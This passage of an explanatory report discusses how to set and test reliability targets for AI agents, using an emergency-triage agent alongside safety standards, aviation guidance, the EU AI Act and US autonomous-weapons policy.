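| SIL 2 | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
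| SIL 4 | From 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 |

A system qualifies for SIL 4 if it fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the standard's SIL 4 band. For systems that work continuously, SIL 4 instead means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

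Rabanser and colleagues also cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That figure is correct, but it applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to regulators' guidance for large aeroplanes, about one flight hour in a million historically ended in a serious accident, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, so the target is partly a convention.

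A triage agent that wrongly labels 10% of emergencies "can wait" would not meet even SIL 1, which requires a failure rate below 10%. The comparison is rough because the standard concerns systems that bring equipment to a safe state, for example by shutting a valve, and a hospital has no equivalent.

These probabilities also work better for hardware than for software. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the records of thousands of similar valves, but every copy of a program has the same design errors. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance, a strict process for writing requirements and checking that the software meets them. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA acknowledges that this method needs significant changes for systems that learn from data. It proposes "learning assurance", which requires evidence that developers have found and corrected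 errors in the learning process and that the model works on data it wasn't trained on. Requiring "one in a billion" in a contract for a triage agent would achieve little without a comparable way to show that the agent meets it.

### How many trials a target demands

If an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where:

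(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials, and with two, about 6,300.

The 95% describes how well the test screens out bad agents. An agent that fails exactly once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier tests ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, so a hospital should ask the supplier about failed tests as well as passed ones.

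Good agents often fail the test too. An agent that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance is 74%. In practice, a hospital that wants to demonstrate a given failure rate needs an agent whose true rate is much lower.

The trials also have to be independent and include enough of the cases that matter. Running 600 patients' records five times each gives fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a consistent agent will mostly repeat its answers. Testing the agent on 3,000 ordinary patients doesn't reliably show how often it misses emergencies. Suppose the department sees 50,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have a dangerous emergency, and it will tolerate sending one of those 1,000 to the waiting room. It then needs 3,000 emergencies to test the agent, which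 is the number it sees in three years.

### Very rare failures and frequent updates

Testing for very rare failures takes too long to be practical. To show a rate below one failure per billion flight hours, an airline would have to fly three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 342 years.

Engineers avoid this problem by combining parts. If two independent units each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each unit separately is feasible. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, because their failures may not be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimated how often this happened. A hospital that runs two copies of one agent therefore has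 to test them as a pair.

If the supplier updates the agent every month, the department sees only about 83 emergencies with each version. Even if the agent catches all of them, the hospital can show only that this version misses fewer than 3.6% of emergencies.

The hospital could instead run each new version on an archive of past emergencies. This is inexpensive and would catch many regressions, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the new version. If developers repeatedly adjust the agent until it passes, they may also fit it to the archive. The hospital should therefore hide part of the archive from them and keep adding recent cases to it.

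Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence in a "reliability case", a written argument that sets out the operating conditions, the measurements and the changes that would require new tests. For an agent that modifies itself, they would treat every change it keeps as a new version. A hospital that finds this too demanding can ask the supplier to freeze the agent between tests, though improvements will then take longer to arrive.

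### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers both high-risk systems and the people who oversee them, but it divides the duties between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 15 requires providers to give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

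None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards before they have to comply.

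The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date matters for the running example. But the National Law Review counts medical devices among the products with embedded AI, and triage software can be a medical device. A supplier would have to establish which rules cover its agent. (Military systems are outside the Act altogether.)

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no number, which is understandable in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and border control. A more serious gap is that a provider can meet the accuracy requirement and a hospital can appoint a trained overseer without anyone measuring how often the AI and the overseer together get the label wrong.

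In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The repair is wrong, although no part appears to have failed when tested by itself.

### European aviation guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers teamwork in more detail than the EU Act and distinguishes two kinds of human–AI teaming. In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps the user achieve the user's goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration (Level 2B), the two pursue a shared goal and can redivide the work as they go, but they never have the same task at the same moment. During a descent, for example, the system might control the speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude.

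Some objectives concern how the user and the system interact. If procedures call for validation of a decision, the system should be able to ask the user for a cross-check, as one pilot asks another. It should give the user enough time to intervene. In complex situations, it should recognise when the user's plan is poor, propose a better one with reasons, and accept a refusal. The user must also learn when conditions have become unsafe for the system.

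The company seeking approval has to meet these objectives, so on paper they bind the design of the agent and its interface. The user keeps full power to override the system at both levels and remains accountable for the operation. The teaming objectives address the design of the team more than Article 14 or Article 15 does, but they set no limit on the team's joint error rate.

EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and it isn't legally binding. Formal rules are on the way, and in November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which covers advanced automation where the human may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

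In its conference paper, EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question that would apply equally well to a hospital.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and weapons to have demonstrated reliability under realistic conditions. It also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, among other rules.

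"Appropriate" is vague, and officials and experts disagree about what the directive requires. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. But in War on the Rocks, a writer who helped update the directive in 2023 calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for the tactical use of force. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, without approving each strike.

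A newer text may already have replaced the 2023 one. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the department that he worried a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment, and asked how it would prevent this (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee has also put the phrase about human judgment into its draft defence bill, which would give it the force of law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

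Realistic tests of a weapon can include its operators, but the directive sets no figure for how often the weapon and operator together must select a lawful target. The table compares the three sets of requirements.

| | Requirements for the agent | Requirements for people | Measured standard for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Appropriate, declared accuracy; a design people can oversee | Competent, trained overseers with authority | None |
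| EASA concept paper (guidance) | Information, explanations and cross-checks suited to teamwork | Keep the override and remain accountable | None in the teaming objectives |
| US directive, 2023 text | Reliability shown under realistic conditions; a design that allows human judgment | Appropriate care and compliance with the law of war | None |

### Blame without control

Critics object that a human check may protect the organisation more than the people its decisions affect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

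Suppose 60 patients an hour pass through triage and a full check takes three minutes, so one clinician can fully check 20 of them. If the agent mislabels 10% of patients, six an hour get a wrong label, and the clinician will catch about two of those errors even if her full checks never fail. She is still recorded as approving all 60 labels. After a death, the hospital can truthfully say that a clinician approved the label, and investigators who look no further will blame her for someone else's staffing decision.

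The defence official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Nobody can hold software responsible, and naming a person gives victims someone to question. But "the operator and the chain of command" covers everyone from the person at the screen to the general who set the pace, and the person at the screen is the easiest to identify. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. Under that doctrine, AI is also expected to increase the tempo of operations, which would leave each operator less time to check unless the military adds operators.

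The best answer to the critics is to hold people responsible for what they control. A clinician should answer for a careless review if she had the time, information and authority to do a good one. If she didn't, the manager who set her workload should answer for the error, and the supplier should answer for defects it concealed. Testing reviews with planted errors helps to enforce this, because a hospital that knows its clinicians catch 15% of these errors at busy times can't credibly present their approval as a safeguard.

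### A sample requirement for the triage agent

The hospital could first specify the operating conditions: adult patients in one department, vital signs entered by a nurse, and named versions of the model, its instructions and the record system. It would count a failure whenever a later case review found a label wrong, or whenever the agent opened a file without permission, even if the label was correct. Pan and colleagues suggest defining an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. Here that means the software enforces the agent's permissions and labels anyone with dangerously low blood pressure "urgent", and the agent can't switch off either control.

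The hospital would then set one limit for labels that a clinician reviews and another for labels that take effect without review. The figures are illustrative.

| | With a clinician's review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final labels | Under 10%, shown by at most 177 in 2,000 patients | Under 2%, shown by at most 29 in 2,000 patients |
| Emergencies labelled "can wait" | Fewer than clinicians miss unaided in a trial on comparable patients | Under 1 in 1,000, shown by none in 3,000 past emergencies |
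| Quality of the check | At least 60% of planted errors caught and at most 5% of correct labels overridden, measured at busy times | Staff can call a clinician for any patient at any time |
| Differences between patients | Error rates reported by age, sex and language | The same, with review restored for any group above the limit |

The permitted numbers of errors are lower than 200 and 40 (10% and 2% of 2,000) because the hospital wants 95% confidence that the true rates are below the 10% and 2% limits. The "under 10%" limit also makes the team clearly better than the clinician alone, who mislabels 12%.

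Error rates don't apply to the choice between two urgent patients who need the last bed. For such choices, the agent would supply forecasts, and the clinician would rank the patients and record her reasons. If the agent were allowed to rank patients, the hospital would publish the ranking weights and check that reordering or rewording the notes doesn't change the ranking.

A named manager would be responsible for giving clinicians enough time to review. Approval would lapse after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools until the hospital had retested whatever the change could affect. The hospital would repeat the planted-error test every three months and would suspend unreviewed use as soon as a wrong label led to serious harm to an emergency patient.

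The agent that errs in 10% of cases would probably qualify for use with review, since the team would mislabel about 170 of 2,000 patients, but it would have no chance of qualifying without review. The agent that errs in 2% would almost certainly fail the "under 2%" test, yet having clinicians review all its labels would raise the error rate to 5.7%, even if they still caught 60% of its errors. The hospital could instead have clinicians review only the patients the agent flags as uncertain, which left 19 errors per 1,000 in the earlier example, and apply the stricter limits to the patients nobody reviews. If the agent is good at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, it has a much better chance of meeting those limits on the rest.
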